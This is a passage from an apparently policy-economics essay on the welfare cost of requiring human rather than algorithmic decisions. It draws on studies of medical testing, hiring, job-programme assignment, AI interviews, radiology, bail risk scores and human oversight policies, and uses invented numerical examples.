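Nobody knows what the test would have found in the untested patients, but those with a blocked artery often return to the hospital. Mullainathan and Obermeyer therefore used later health outcomes to check whether the doctors had made a mistake or had information the algorithm lacked. If the untested patients whom the algorithm rated high-risk had done well afterwards, the doctors would have been right not to test them.

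Later outcomes do not prove a mistake in any single case. A patient may die of something the test would not have detected, or the doctor may have skipped the test because the patient was too frail for surgery. The researchers therefore used a natural experiment. Staff on some hospital shifts test more patients than staff on others, and patients do not choose their shift on that basis.

The example below uses invented numbers to calculate a value per test from such a comparison. Each row compares 1,000 patients who arrive on low-testing shifts with 1,000 similar patients who arrive on high-testing shifts.

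| Predicted risk | Tests: low / high shifts | Deaths: low / high shifts | Result of 100 more tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 200 / 300 | 50 / 46 | 4 fewer deaths |
| Low | 100 / 200 | 5 / 5 | No change |

Suppose a test costs $3,000 and each prevented death adds ten years of life. Excluding treatment costs, the extra tests on high-risk patients cost $7,500 per life-year, while those on low-risk patients cost $300,000 in total and add no life-years. The average over both groups is $15,000 per life-year, which looks like good value even though half the tests were useless. Using a single value per test would hide this mistake, and cutting tests equally in both groups would save money but lead to more deaths.

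Mullainathan and Obermeyer report that their natural experiment confirmed both over-testing and under-testing. The experiment does not require comparing tested patients with untested ones, but it assumes that shifts differ only in how often patients are tested. If other care also differs on the busier or better staffed shifts, some of the difference in outcomes is not due to testing.

In *Diagnosing Physician Error with Machine Learning*, a set of slides on the same research, Obermeyer and Mullainathan put the share of wasted tests at up to 90%. But a test that finds nothing can still be worth doing. If missing a heart attack is ten times as bad as a needless test, a doctor should test anyone with a risk above 9%, and most tests on patients near that threshold will find nothing. Their proposal to move some tests from low-risk patients to untested high-risk ones is a stronger case for change.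 Like re-ranking defendants at a fixed release rate, this could reduce both kinds of error without requiring agreement on a loss ratio.

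## Wages and job matches in hiring and job placement

When an employer rejects an applicant, somebody else usually gets the job, so one applicant's lost wages are often another's gain. For the rejected applicant alone, wages look like the easiest loss to price because they are already in money. If the job pays $30,000 a year, an analyst can say what the applicant loses without a survey or quality-of-life weight.

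Suppose an employer has one vacancy that pays $30,000 a year and two unemployed applicants. Ana would produce work worth $40,000 a year, and Ben would produce work worth $36,000. The manager picks Ben, but an algorithm would have picked Ana.

| | Yearly effect of hiring Ana instead of Ben |
|---|---|
| Ana | Gains $30,000 |
| Ben | Loses $30,000 |
| The employer | Gains $4,000 |
| Society as a whole | Gains $4,000 |

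An analyst who counted only Ana's wages would overstate the social gain more than sevenfold.

Society's gain can also become a loss. If Ana already has a job elsewhere and produces $38,000 there, hiring Ben leaves both of them employed, with a total output of $74,000. Hiring Ana leaves Ben unemployed, and total output falls to $40,000 unless her old employer replaces her. The algorithm's choice of Ana is still worth $4,000 to the employer, but it costs society $34,000. If Ben instead gets Ana's old job and produces $36,000 there, society gains $2,000. The social value of a better hiring decision therefore depends partly on what happens at other firms, which the employer's records don't cover.

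The employer's records are also incomplete, because rejected applicants have no recorded performance (the selective labels problem). Some researchers instead use another evaluator's judgment. In the field experiments in *Better Together* (2025), recruiters shortlisted candidates for real vacancies, and some of the recruiters had reports on AI-led interviews to help them. Hiring managers then interviewed the shortlisted candidates and passed or failed them, without knowing which recruiters had seen the reports. Keeping the managers unaware makes the comparison fair, but a pass is still a manager's prediction rather than a record of work.

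### Job tests and managers who overrule them

Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, used a more concrete outcome, how long new workers stayed. The *Quarterly Journal of Economics* published the study in 2018, but the figures here come from the 2017 revision of the working paper. The study covers 15 firms that hired for the same kind of low-skilled service job, similar to data entry or call centre work. Applicants answered an online questionnaire, and an algorithm rated them green (high potential), yellow (moderate) or red (low). Managers saw the ratings but could hire whomever they preferred.

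The firms introduced the test at different times in different locations, so the researchers could compare workers hired with and without it. Among nearly 266,000 hires, workers hired with the test stayed just over 25% longer. This observed gain comes from giving managers a score while leaving the decision to them.

Hoffman and his co-authors measured overrides by counting "exceptions", such as hiring a yellow applicant while a green one went without a job. Suppose three greens and two yellows apply for two jobs, and the manager hires one of each. That makes two exceptions, because the yellow was hired over two greens. Hiring both yellows would have made six, the maximum, because each would have been hired over three greens. The manager's exception rate is therefore 2/6, or 33%. The average rate in the study was 22%.

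Managers who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner. When a manager's exception rate was one standard deviation higher (roughly 10 percentage points), their hires' stays were 6% shorter, even among managers at the same location with similar applicants. Locations with more exceptions also gained less from the test.

These managers may have had worse luck. The data don't include job offers, so a manager who hired a yellow applicant after every green one had turned the job down would seem to have overruled the test. But the result also held where there were at least as many green applicants as jobs, which makes bad luck a less likely explanation.

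The researchers also looked at applicants whom managers passed over at first but hired in a later month. These greens stayed about 4% longer than the yellows hired ahead of them, though that estimate is imprecise. Greens stayed about 14% longer, and yellows about 12% longer, than the reds hired ahead of them. This comparison partly avoids the selective labels problem, but only for applicants whom managers eventually hired.

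Output per hour, available for about a quarter of hires, was no higher for managers who overrode the test more often, so they don't appear to have gained faster workers in return for shorter stays. The evidence that frequent overrides were mistakes is therefore fairly good. It doesn't establish that banning overrides would be best, because no firm in the study hired strictly by the test. Hoffman and colleagues warn that limiting discretion could demoralise managers and could be a mistake for those who have valuable private information.

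### Turning tenure into money

For an employer, the main benefit of longer stays is having fewer workers to replace. An employer with 100 positions to keep filled makes this many hires a year:

Hires per year = 100 × 365 / average stay in days

Suppose an employer keeps 100 jobs filled all year and the average stay is 200 days, an invented figure. It needs about 183 hires a year. If the test lengthens stays by 25%, to 250 days, it needs only 146. At $2,000 to recruit and train each replacement, the test saves $73,000 a year. Managers who overrule the test more often, with an exception rate one standard deviation higher, would shorten the average stay by 6%, from 200 days to 188. The employer would then need about 12 more hires, costing $23,000. This is closer to the cost of overruling the test than the $73,000, which is the value of having the test.

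Extra days are also worth more than the average day because they come after training is finished. The median worker who left one of these firms had stayed 99 days, and the firms paid for training that lasted from a week or two to a couple of months or more. If training takes 30 days, that worker does 69 days of useful work. A 25% longer stay adds about 25 days, all of them useful, so useful work rises by 36%.

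None of this measures what workers gain. Someone who leaves after 99 days for a better-paid job gains from leaving, even though the employer records the hire as a bad match. Someone who leaves and spends six months unemployed may have lost a lot. To tell these cases apart, researchers would need earnings records for both hired and rejected applicants, like the tax data that Dobbie and colleagues used to study detention. Society's gain would include the saved training costs, which are real resources, and any change in total output across firms.

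### Assigning people to programmes and places

Public agencies often decide where to send people rather than whom to accept. In 1998, Swiss caseworkers assigned unemployed people to different employment programmes. In *What is the value added by caseworkers?*, Lechner and Smith (2007) compared the caseworkers' choices with random assignment and with statistical rules based on each person's recorded characteristics.

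An invented example shows how a rule can raise employment without adding programme places. Each programme has 100 places, and the table gives the share of people who would have a job a year later.

| | Language course | Wage subsidy |
|---|---|---|
| 100 recent immigrants | 50% | 40% |
| 100 older clerks | 30% | 50% |

If half of each group goes to each programme, 85 people find work. If all the immigrants take the course and all the clerks get the subsidy, 100 do.

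Lechner and Smith found that caseworkers' assignments led to about the same employment rate as random assignment. The statistical rules did substantially better, even when programme places were limited. The choice of programme can matter. Gerfin and Lechner, in *A Microeconometric Evaluation of Active Labour Market Policy in Switzerland*, found that a wage subsidy for temporary jobs improved people's chances of employment, while traditional employment programmes reduced them.

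But the gain from statistical assignment was simulated. The researchers estimated how people would have fared in other programmes from the results of similar people whom caseworkers had sent to those programmes. As in the bail studies, this method could hide the caseworkers' skill if they used information missing from the records, such as a clerk's good contacts.

*Targeting Labour Market Programmes* (Behncke, Frölich and Lechner, 2009) reports a later randomised experiment that tested such a system in Swiss employment offices. Half of the caseworkers in the pilot offices used software that predicted each client's prospects in every programme and suggested the best one, and the other half did not. The researchers concluded that caseworkers need stronger incentives to comply with such systems, which suggests that many did not follow the advice. The simulated gain, like the one in the New York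 bail study, assumes full compliance.

Refugee resettlement is a similar matching problem, with towns or regions in place of programmes. Bansak, Ferwerda and colleagues, in *Improving refugee integration through data-driven algorithmic assignment* (2018), used machine learning to find which kinds of refugees do well in each location, and a separate procedure to assign people to the available places. On historical data from the United States and Switzerland, the algorithm's assignments raised predicted employment by roughly 40–70% over existing practice.

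Stanford Graduate School of Business (2018) reported a predicted 73% rise in employment for asylum seekers who arrived in Switzerland in 2013. That would mean 11 more people in work per 100 if 15 would have worked anyway, or 29 more if 40 would have.

Bansak describes these gains as projected, and the projection assumes that past results will still hold when the algorithm changes who goes where. If two trained cooks a year have found work in a town and the algorithm sends it twenty, its restaurants may not have enough openings for them all.

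### Job interviews conducted by AI

*Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) reports the largest of these field experiments, run in the Philippines in 2025 with a recruitment firm that hires customer service staff. The experiment randomly assigned 67,056 eligible applications to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. In all three groups, a human recruiter reviewed the interview and a standardised test, then decided whether to offer the job. The table compares the first two groups.

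| Per 10,000 applications | Human interviewer | AI interviewer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Received an offer | 870 | 973 | 103 more (12%) |
| Started the job | 563 | 662 | 99 more (18%) |
| Still employed after a month | 462 | 542 | 80 more (17%) |

These gains were observed, but they come from changing how information was collected for a human decision-maker. A law requiring a person to make hiring decisions would have allowed every part of this trial, so the results can't be used to estimate the welfare cost of such a law.

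The AI interviews led to more hires but not longer stays. Of those who started work, 82% in both groups were still there after a month. Equal retention is still good for the firm because it suggests that the additional workers were no worse than the others. Jabarian and Henkel's paper also reports 6% better retention among everyone who accepted an offer, including those who never started. Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* instead applies that figure to people who accepted and started. The 2026 version of the paper reports no decline in the productivity of hired workers. After the 2025 study ended, Jabarian took an unpaid advisory post at the recruitment firm.

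The jobs pay about $280 to $435 a month, so 80 more people working for a month earn a total of $22,400 to $34,800, or only $2 to $3 per application. The workers' gain is probably smaller than this, because applicants often apply to several recruitment firms at once and some of the 80 would have found similar work elsewhere.

The firm's savings are also uncertain. Jabarian and Henkel estimate that an interview costs $2.48 with a human in a low-wage country and between $1.30 and $3.03 with AI, but these are adjusted figures rather than the firm's accounts. Among people who applied remotely and were hired, the median time from application to starting work was 22 days with AI and 19 without, because recruiters took longer to review the AI interviews.

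Jabarian and Reshidi study the group with a choice of interviewer in a follow-up, which Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring* summarises. In the original trial, 78% of those who chose picked the AI, and they had lower test scores on average than those who picked a human. The firm can therefore infer something about an applicant's ability from this choice.

Jabarian and Reshidi used a model based on the trial to estimate the effects on firms' welfare, measured by the quality and retention of hires, and on workers' welfare, measured by employment. If firms ignore the applicant's choice, they hire more people, including more weak matches, so firms lose and workers gain. If firms use that choice without applicants knowing, hiring becomes more accurate and firms gain, but low-ability applicants do worse.

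### From a rise in employment to yearly earnings

Suppose an employment office assigns 1,000 clients by algorithm. Six months later, 460 of them have jobs, compared with 400 of 1,000 similar clients whom caseworkers assigned. The jobs pay $24,000 a year. A simple conversion is to multiply the 60 extra jobs by $24,000 to get $1.44 million.

The comparison group already accounts for clients who would have found work within six months anyway, but others would have found it a little later, so the gap may shrink. If it falls steadily from 60 people to 20 over the following year, it averages 40, and the gain in earnings for that year is $960,000.

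Some of these jobs would otherwise have gone to other people. Economists call this displacement, and it reduces the gain to society but not the gain to the office's clients.

| Share of jobs that others would have had | Net extra years of work | Net gain in earnings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | $960,000 |
| 30% | 28 | $672,000 |
| 70% | 12 | $288,000 |
| All | 0 | $0 |

With 30% displacement, the social gain is less than half of the original $1.44 million. This assumes that the displaced workers would have earned the same wage and that they find no other job that year.

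Earnings also differ from what clients gain. If a client loses $8,000 a year in benefits on starting work, they are only $16,000 better off. Taxpayers save the other $8,000, so the estimated gain to society stays the same. That estimate should be lower if the client gives up something else of value, such as time caring for a child.

Even a randomised trial can miss displacement. Suppose 430 people in each group would have had jobs without the algorithm, and it helps 30 clients get jobs that would otherwise have gone to people in the comparison group. Then 460 people in the treated group and 400 in the comparison group will have jobs, a gap of 60, although total employment hasn't changed. To detect this, researchers can use the algorithm for most clients in some towns and few in others, then check whether jobseekers who don't get its help do worse in the towns where most clients do.

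The amount of displacement depends on the jobs. When several qualified people want one vacancy, almost any hire displaces someone. Gerfin and Lechner studied a Swiss wage subsidy for temporary jobs that unemployed people would not otherwise have taken. The subsidy may therefore have displaced fewer jobseekers, although subsidised workers could still replace a firm's regular staff.

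## What a rule requiring human decisions changes

The welfare cost of a rule requiring human decisions is welfare under the system that would be adopted without the rule, minus welfare under the rule. An accuracy gap instead compares people deciding alone with an algorithm deciding alone. A law might require judges to set bail but let them see a risk score, and if it were repealed, courts might still not let software set bail. The accuracy gap compares the same two systems as the welfare cost only if the rule bans algorithmic advice and decisions would be fully automated without it.

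### Four ways to divide the work

An organisation can leave decisions to people alone, give people an algorithm's advice, let the algorithm decide everything, or let the algorithm decide most cases and send selected ones to people. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) estimated the accuracy of all four approaches on the same task. They paid online participants to judge whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. The algorithm was the language model GPT-4o, which had no internet access and estimated the probability that each statement was true. The researchers calibrated these probabilities, so about 70% of statements given a 70% probability were true.

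| System | Statements classified correctly |
|---|---|
| People alone | 67.3% |
| People who see the AI's probability | 73.5% |
| AI alone | 73.3% |
| AI decides when confident, people with advice decide the rest | 75.1% |

The 73.5% comes from 1,501 participants who each judged 30 statements, and the 73.3% is what they would have scored by copying the AI. The other two figures are predictions based on the same data. In a second experiment, the researchers tested five systems, including the two these predictions describe, and every result was within 1.6 percentage points of its prediction. An error of 1.6 points would equal the whole difference between 73.5% and 75.1%, but the systems ranked in the predicted order.

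The accuracy gap between people and the AI is 6 percentage points. The next table shows how much requiring human decisions would reduce accuracy, in percentage points, assuming people get advice wherever the law allows it.

| System adopted without the mandate | Cost if the mandate allows advice | Cost if the mandate forbids advice |
|---|---|---|
| People with advice | 0 | 6.2 |
| AI alone | −0.2 | 6.0 |
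| AI decides when confident, people decide the rest | 1.6 | 7.8 |

The 6-point gap appears in only one cell of the table. Virginia's bail law and the EU's Article 14 both allow algorithmic advice, so the middle column applies to them. The largest figure in that column is about a quarter of the 6-point gap.

Dividing the cases between people and the AI works best here because they do well on different statements. When the AI's probability was 50%, participants would have been right half the time by copying the AI, but they were right 62% of the time. When the probability was below 33% or above 69%, they did worse than if they had copied the AI. They also spent about 40% less time on statements the AI rated as certain to be true than on statements it rated at 50%.

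Someone who correctly combined the AI's information with their own would never do worse than the AI on average, because they could always copy it. A rule that requires human decisions but allows AI advice can therefore reduce accuracy only if people use the advice badly. In this experiment, participants mostly erred by trusting their own judgment too much. Of the statements they called definitely false, 29% were true.

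These figures also depend on the AI model. Agarwal and his co-authors estimated what would happen if GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026, replaced GPT-4o. The best system would still send a substantial share of statements to people, though a much smaller one than with GPT-4o, and it would be barely more accurate than the AI alone. A mandate that was harmless compared with full automation can therefore become harmful as the AI improves.

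### The parts of the cost

The earlier formula multiplied the accuracy gap by the share of it that a mandate keeps open. That share combines several effects, which can be separated when the mandate allows advice:

Cost of the mandate = cases that would switch to the algorithm × (harm from mistaken overrides − benefit of useful overrides + staff time − benefit of human checks when conditions change − value placed on a human decision)

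Each term in the brackets is an average dollar amount per case. Suppose an agency makes 10,000 decisions a year, and its staff would make 2,000 errors on their own while the algorithm would make 1,500. At $1,000 per error, the accuracy gap is worth $500,000 a year. But if the agency would keep its current system even without the mandate, perhaps because it fears lawsuits, no cases switch and the mandate costs nothing.

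Suppose that without the mandate, the agency would let the algorithm decide 4,000 routine cases. Under the mandate, staff decide these cases after seeing the algorithm's recommendations, and they override 400 of them.

| Part | Effect on the yearly cost of the mandate |
|---|---|
| 240 overrides that replace a right answer with a wrong one | +$240,000 |
| 160 overrides that correct an error, using information only staff have | −$160,000 |
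| Staff time, at $10 per case | +$40,000 |
| A change in conditions every fifth year, when staff catch 300 extra errors | −$60,000 |
| Value that applicants place on a human decision, at $20 per case | −$80,000 |
| Total | −$20,000 |

Requiring human decisions saves $20,000 a year, even though the algorithm is more accurate than the staff and most overrides are mistakes. If applicants didn't care who decided, the requirement would cost $60,000 a year.

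The number of cases that would switch is the hardest figure to get from an accuracy study, because it depends on budgets, liability, other laws and public opinion. Making an algorithm reliable can cost far more for the hardest cases than for routine ones. Many organisations would therefore automate only some of their decisions even if the law let them automate everything.

Overrides can improve decisions when staff use information that only they have, but they can also do harm. An analyst who assumes that overrides are always errors or always improvements leaves out one of these effects.

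Conditions can change, for example when a new law alters who comes before a court. An algorithm trained on New York defendants from 2008 to 2013 would have no data on the city's courts after the 2020 bail reform. Developers can recalibrate an algorithm when conditions change slowly, but they need recent outcomes to do it, and some of those may be missing because of selective labels. A judge may notice the change sooner.

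Some people value a human decision for reasons other than accuracy, and would accept a slightly higher risk of error for the chance to explain their situation to a person. That value is part of welfare, but an analyst should measure it rather than choose a figure that justifies the mandate. It may disappear if the official spends ten seconds on the case and accepts whatever the algorithm recommends.

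### What people do with advice

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pools 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured how well people performed alone, how well the AI performed alone and how well the two performed together. The paper puts the results on a common scale, Hedges' g, which is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation.

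People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone by 0.23 (0.07 to 0.39). The second comparison is slightly biased against the combination, because the higher of two measured scores is more likely to have benefited from luck. The results also depend on which was better alone. When the AI was better, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54, and when people were better, the combination beat them by 0.46.

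One of the experiments used the same interface and an equally accurate AI for different tasks, two of which show the contrast:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |

For hotel reviews, a rule that required human decisions but allowed AI advice would lose 4 points of accuracy compared with full automation, although the gap between people and the AI alone is 18 points. For birds, the same rule would gain 17 points. Vaccaro and her co-authors suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. If so, advice is least likely to close the gap when the AI is more accurate than people, which is when the gap is used as an argument against mandates.

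The same researchers, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), repeated the exercise for generative AI, which produces text or images, in *AutoAnalysis*. They pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers, nearly all of them new. People with AI beat people alone by 0.53 but fell short of whichever was better, people alone or AI alone, by 0.35 (0.18 to 0.52). Only 171 results included a test of the AI alone, so the other results, over nine-tenths of the total, cannot show how much people add to or subtract from the AI's own performance. AI agents did most of the searching and data extraction, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage.

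Combinations did better when people and the AI handled different parts of a task. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a reason for further experiments, because the studies that divided the work may also have differed in other ways. Their averages combine very different tasks and measures, including accuracy, speed and creative quality. Converting 0.35 standard deviations into missed cancers or detention days requires knowing how many errors a standard deviation represents in a particular job.

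### Radiologists with an AI's predictions

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) tests advice to professionals more directly. In its experiment, 227 radiologists read chest X-rays from 324 past patients, with access to the AI's predictions, the patient's clinical history, both or neither. The AI, which had only the X-ray, was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists and had an AUC of 0.85. An ideal combination of its predictions and theirs would have reached 0.88.

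Seeing the AI's predictions moved the radiologists' estimates about 18% closer to the AI's but did not significantly improve their accuracy on average. Clinical history reduced their average error by 4%. So the radiologists could use information that the AI lacked, but they did not combine it well with the AI's predictions. Those predictions improved decisions when they gave a disease a very low probability and made decisions worse when they gave it an intermediate one.

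Agarwal and colleagues found that the radiologists gave the AI too little weight and treated its prediction as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same image. Suppose a patient has a 50% chance of having a disease, and a shadow on the X-ray raises a radiologist's estimate to 60%. The AI's estimate is also 60%, because of the same shadow. If the radiologist treats this as new evidence, the odds become 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 to 1, a probability of 69%. The correct estimate is still 60%, because the AI's prediction adds no new evidence.

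Given these mistakes, the researchers calculate that most cases should go either to a radiologist who doesn't see the AI's prediction or to the AI alone. A mandate for human decisions would rule out using the AI alone, but radiologists could still decide without seeing its prediction. A hospital could comply by showing them the prediction only when it is likely to help. The welfare cost of a mandate therefore depends partly on how well organisations design the work that people must still do.

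Advice didn't save time either, as radiologists took about 4% longer with it. The researchers paid teleradiology companies $7.50 to $13 per reading. At those rates, having radiologists read 100,000 routine X-rays a year would cost $750,000 to $1.3 million. But hospitals might not save that money if a state repealed its mandate, because the medical AI tools that US regulators have approved typically support doctors rather than replace them.

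Most of these diseases have no definitive test, so the study counts a disease as present if five chest specialists gave it an average probability above 50%. The radiologists' errors are therefore disagreements with other radiologists. The main results held under several other ways of deciding whether a disease was present, including one that used only clear-cut cases.

### Risk scores in court

From 2003, Virginia gave its judges risk scores for some people convicted of non-violent felonies, mainly to divert low-risk offenders from prison. Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac (2024) found in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* that judges gave shorter sentences to people with low scores and longer ones to people with high scores, but found no robust evidence that reoffending fell. The scores' influence faded over time.

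Judges often departed from the scores to be lenient with young defendants, who have a high risk of reoffending. Courts have long treated youth as a reason for mercy, so this leniency may have a benefit that accuracy measures omit, rather than being a mistake. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, judges were also more lenient than the tool advised towards people who were married or employed, and harsher towards Black defendants. A single override rate would count both the leniency towards young defendants and the harsher treatment of Black defendants, although only the leniency could reduce the welfare loss from requiring human decisions.

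Stevenson and Doleac also simulated judges always following the tool's advice on diversion. Fewer people would have gone to prison and sentences would have been shorter, but reoffending would have been slightly higher. The simulation assumes that people in prison would have reoffended at the same rate as released people with the same score, and so that judges knew nothing useful beyond the score. Even on that assumption, the value of full compliance depends on how the cost of a prison term compares with the cost of a crime.

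A meta-analysis of 22 observational studies, also described by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, found that risk tools reduced the odds of incarceration by 37% and the odds of reoffending by 15%. If 40% of defendants would otherwise go to jail, a 37% fall in the odds would lower that share to about 30%. That would be a large benefit from advice alone, but more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias. In the Wisconsin trial, which randomized whether judges saw the score, seeing it made no significant difference to their error rates.

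### Replacing some decision-makers

A mandate that covers every decision also rules out replacing only the people who do worse than the algorithm. In *Statistical Tests for Replacing Human Decision Makers with Algorithms*, Feng, Hong and colleagues (2024) developed a way to choose whom to replace. They applied it to doctors in China who assess the risk of an abnormal birth during free health checks for couples planning to have a child.

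They looked for doctors whose operating point lay below the algorithm's ROC curve, but a doctor's operating point is uncertain. The typical doctor made about 400 diagnoses, and if 5% of those pregnancies went badly, there would be only 20 cases from which to measure sensitivity. A doctor who flagged 8 of the 20 would have a measured sensitivity of 40%, but the true figure could be from about 20% to 60%.

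Feng and colleagues therefore replaced a doctor with the algorithm only when they had strong evidence that the algorithm was better, which was the case for 46.1% of doctors. On separate data, the mix of remaining doctors and algorithm had a 46.6% higher sensitivity and a 10.1% lower false positive rate than the doctors alone. They replaced 51.2% of doctors who had worked only in township clinics and 39.8% of those who had worked only in county hospitals.

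Both error rates fell, so the result doesn't depend on a loss ratio. But it assumes that each doctor applies the same threshold to every patient. A doctor who used a lower threshold for couples with more to lose could look unskilled. And if a doctor's warning led a couple to get treatment that prevented an abnormal birth, the warning would appear in the records as a false positive.

A similar approach might suit bail, where about 10% of judges in the mid-Atlantic study appeared to beat the algorithm. But the study could not reliably identify them, so a court that tried to keep only the best judges would often choose wrongly. Rambachan looked for types of cases in which New York judges made systematic prediction mistakes. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that using an algorithm for only those cases was better than leaving every case to the judges. Whether it was better to use the algorithm for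 every case depended on policy preferences.

### Limiting the number of overrides

Another possibility is to let an algorithm or fixed rule make the default decision and give staff a limited number of overrides. *Budgeting Discretion* (Pokharel, Das and Fowler, 2026) models this for homeless services, where a caseworker may want to move a household from an emergency shelter to scarce transitional housing. Using an override now leaves one fewer for later, so the caseworker should use it only if the gain exceeds the expected value of saving it.

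Suppose a caseworker has one override and two weeks left. Each week, an override has a 50% chance of achieving nothing, a 25% chance of bringing a $500 benefit, and a 25% chance of bringing a $3,500 benefit. Saving the override for the second week is therefore worth $1,000 on average, so in the first week she should pass up a $500 benefit but take a $3,500 one. This plan is worth $1,625 on average, compared with $1,500 if she uses the override at the first chance to do any good. With an override available in both weeks, she could expect $2,000. In this example, the limit costs at least $375, but it could still be worthwhile if it discouraged enough mistaken overrides, which the model leaves out.

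Pokharel and colleagues prove that, under fairly general conditions, how often a caseworker should override depends on the shape of the distribution of benefits, not on their overall size. She should save her overrides if a few cases bring enormous benefits, and use them early if the benefits are all similar. A low override rate is therefore not evidence that human judgment adds little, since the few overrides may bring large benefits.

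The researchers also examined records from homeless services in St. Louis. They had to infer the default rule from past assignments, so an "override" in the data is a departure from a statistical pattern rather than a recorded refusal of advice. Caseworkers overrode the default in favour of a type of housing more often when places in it had recently become free, and overrides peaked on Mondays and early in the financial year. The researchers call these findings descriptive, and staffing and intake schedules could explain some of them. The records support the idea that caseworkers ration their discretion, but they don't show whether the households did better as a result.

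### Whether oversight catches errors

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green reviewed 41 policies that require human oversight and concluded that people are generally unable to do what the policies expect of them. They accept some wrong outputs and reject some right ones. In an earlier experiment by Green and Yiling Chen, people who received a risk score predicted more accurately than people who didn't, but less accurately than the score alone.

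Green's second objection is that oversight rules make faulty tools look safe. An agency can answer criticism of an algorithm by saying that an official makes the final decision, and then blame the official when something goes wrong. He would require an agency to justify using the algorithm at all, show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and then submit both to public review before using the tool.

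If Green is right about legitimacy, the public might not accept the algorithm without the promise of human oversight, and the agency would go on using people alone. The cost of the mandate would then be welfare with people alone minus welfare with people who receive advice. In the fact-checking experiment, accuracy was 67.3% for people alone and 73.5% for people with advice, so the mandate would improve accuracy by 6.2 points by making the AI acceptable. If the tool were biased or badly calibrated, making it acceptable could do harm, even though the agency would never have fully automated the decision.

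The usual reply is that some cases need a person to decide them because the records are wrong or leave out extenuating circumstances. The sample of unusual rulings from Harris County fits this reply, and Manchanda and colleagues add that data errors are widespread in criminal justice records.

This is a good argument for giving people a way to reach a human decision-maker, but a weaker one for having an official confirm every decision. Suppose an algorithm decides 10,000 cases and is wrong in only 200, where the records contain an error. If officials review every case, catch half of the errors and mistakenly override 3% of the other decisions, they correct 100 decisions and turn 294 correct ones into wrong ones. Suppose instead that officials review only the 500 cases in which someone requests a review, and that these include 120 of the 200 errors. With more time for each case, they correct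 90 decisions and get about 11 wrong that the algorithm had right. The second system leaves fewer wrong decisions and needs a twentieth of the reviews, but it doesn't help the 80 people who didn't know that their records were wrong or how to complain.

Accountability is also a reason to keep a person involved. A defendant can ask a magistrate for reasons and appeal against the ruling, which is valuable even when the ruling was correct. But an official who cannot tell whether an output is right has no reasons of her own to give. Agencies can test whether their reviewers can tell by adding cases with known errors to the queue and counting how many the reviewers correct. They also need to count how many correct outputs the reviewers overturn, since someone who rejected everything would catch every error.

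## From single studies to a total cost

Estimating the total cost of human-authority mandates requires four numbers for each field: how many decisions the mandates cover, how much less accurate those decisions are than an algorithm's, the welfare cost of each extra error, and the share of decisions that would change without the mandates. Accuracy studies measure only the accuracy gap, and only in the settings they studied.

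### Scaling up a bail estimate

Angelova and colleagues estimated that judges' overrides raise misconduct by 2.4 percentage points in one mid-Atlantic city. If that held for a million released defendants, 24,000 more would miss court or be arrested. The study's figures imply an average cost of about $9,300 per offence, so the total would be about $224 million.

The 2.4-point gap is a difference between two misconduct rates among released defendants, so it should be multiplied by the number released. The city released 83% of defendants. At that rate, 830,000 of every million arrested defendants would be released, and the gap would amount to about 20,000 extra cases of misconduct. Applying the 2.4 points to everyone arrested would overstate the total by a fifth.

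Angelova and colleagues put the yearly effect in their city at about 300 offences, worth $2.8 million. Their sample has about 11,100 cases a year, of which about 9,200 ended in release. But 2.4% of 9,200 is only about 220. The difference may come from defendants who committed several offences or from cases outside the sample.

The million is also just a round number. US police make over 10 million arrests a year, according to Kleinberg and colleagues, but not every arrest leads to a bail decision.

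The gap may differ in other courts. Judges in the mid-Atlantic city usually decide before the hearing, from a written report that includes the algorithm's scores. The hearing is by video, generally lasts under five minutes and almost never includes a prosecutor. Judges who question defendants and hear full arguments have more information. That could shrink the gap, or widen it if the information distracts them.

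It is also unclear whether to apply the 2.4 points to other places as a fixed number or as a proportion of the local misconduct rate. In the city studied, 2.4 points is about 15% of the average misconduct rate of 15.9%. The same proportion would be 4.5 points where 30% of released defendants commit misconduct and 1.2 points where 8% do.

The share of decisions that a mandate would change matters even more, since courts might keep judges in charge without one. The gap could also have the opposite sign, as the contrast between Wisconsin and Utah suggests. The table shows how many more defendants per million released would commit misconduct because of a mandate. Negative numbers mean the mandate prevents misconduct.

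| Judges' misconduct rate minus the algorithm's | 10% of decisions would change | 25% would change | All would change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 points | 4,500 | 11,250 | 45,000 |
| 2.4 points | 2,400 | 6,000 | 24,000 |
| 1.2 points | 1,200 | 3,000 | 12,000 |
| −1.2 points | −1,200 | −3,000 | −12,000 |

At $9,300 per case, the mandate could cost about $420 million or save about $110 million. The gaps in the table are illustrations, and the true national gap could fall outside their range. Even in the city studied, the margin of error runs from about 1.4 to 3.4 percentage points, or 14,000 to 34,000 cases per million.

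The total also depends on how a court uses a better ranking. Angelova and colleagues calculate that the city could instead release everyone, about 1,950 more people a year, and still have a lower misconduct rate. They value this at $58 million a year in earnings and government benefits, about 20 times the $2.8 million from reducing misconduct at the same release rate. But the $58 million depends on two equally uncertain estimates, one that judges do worse than random release and one of lost lifetime earnings.

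### Waiting for safer driverless cars

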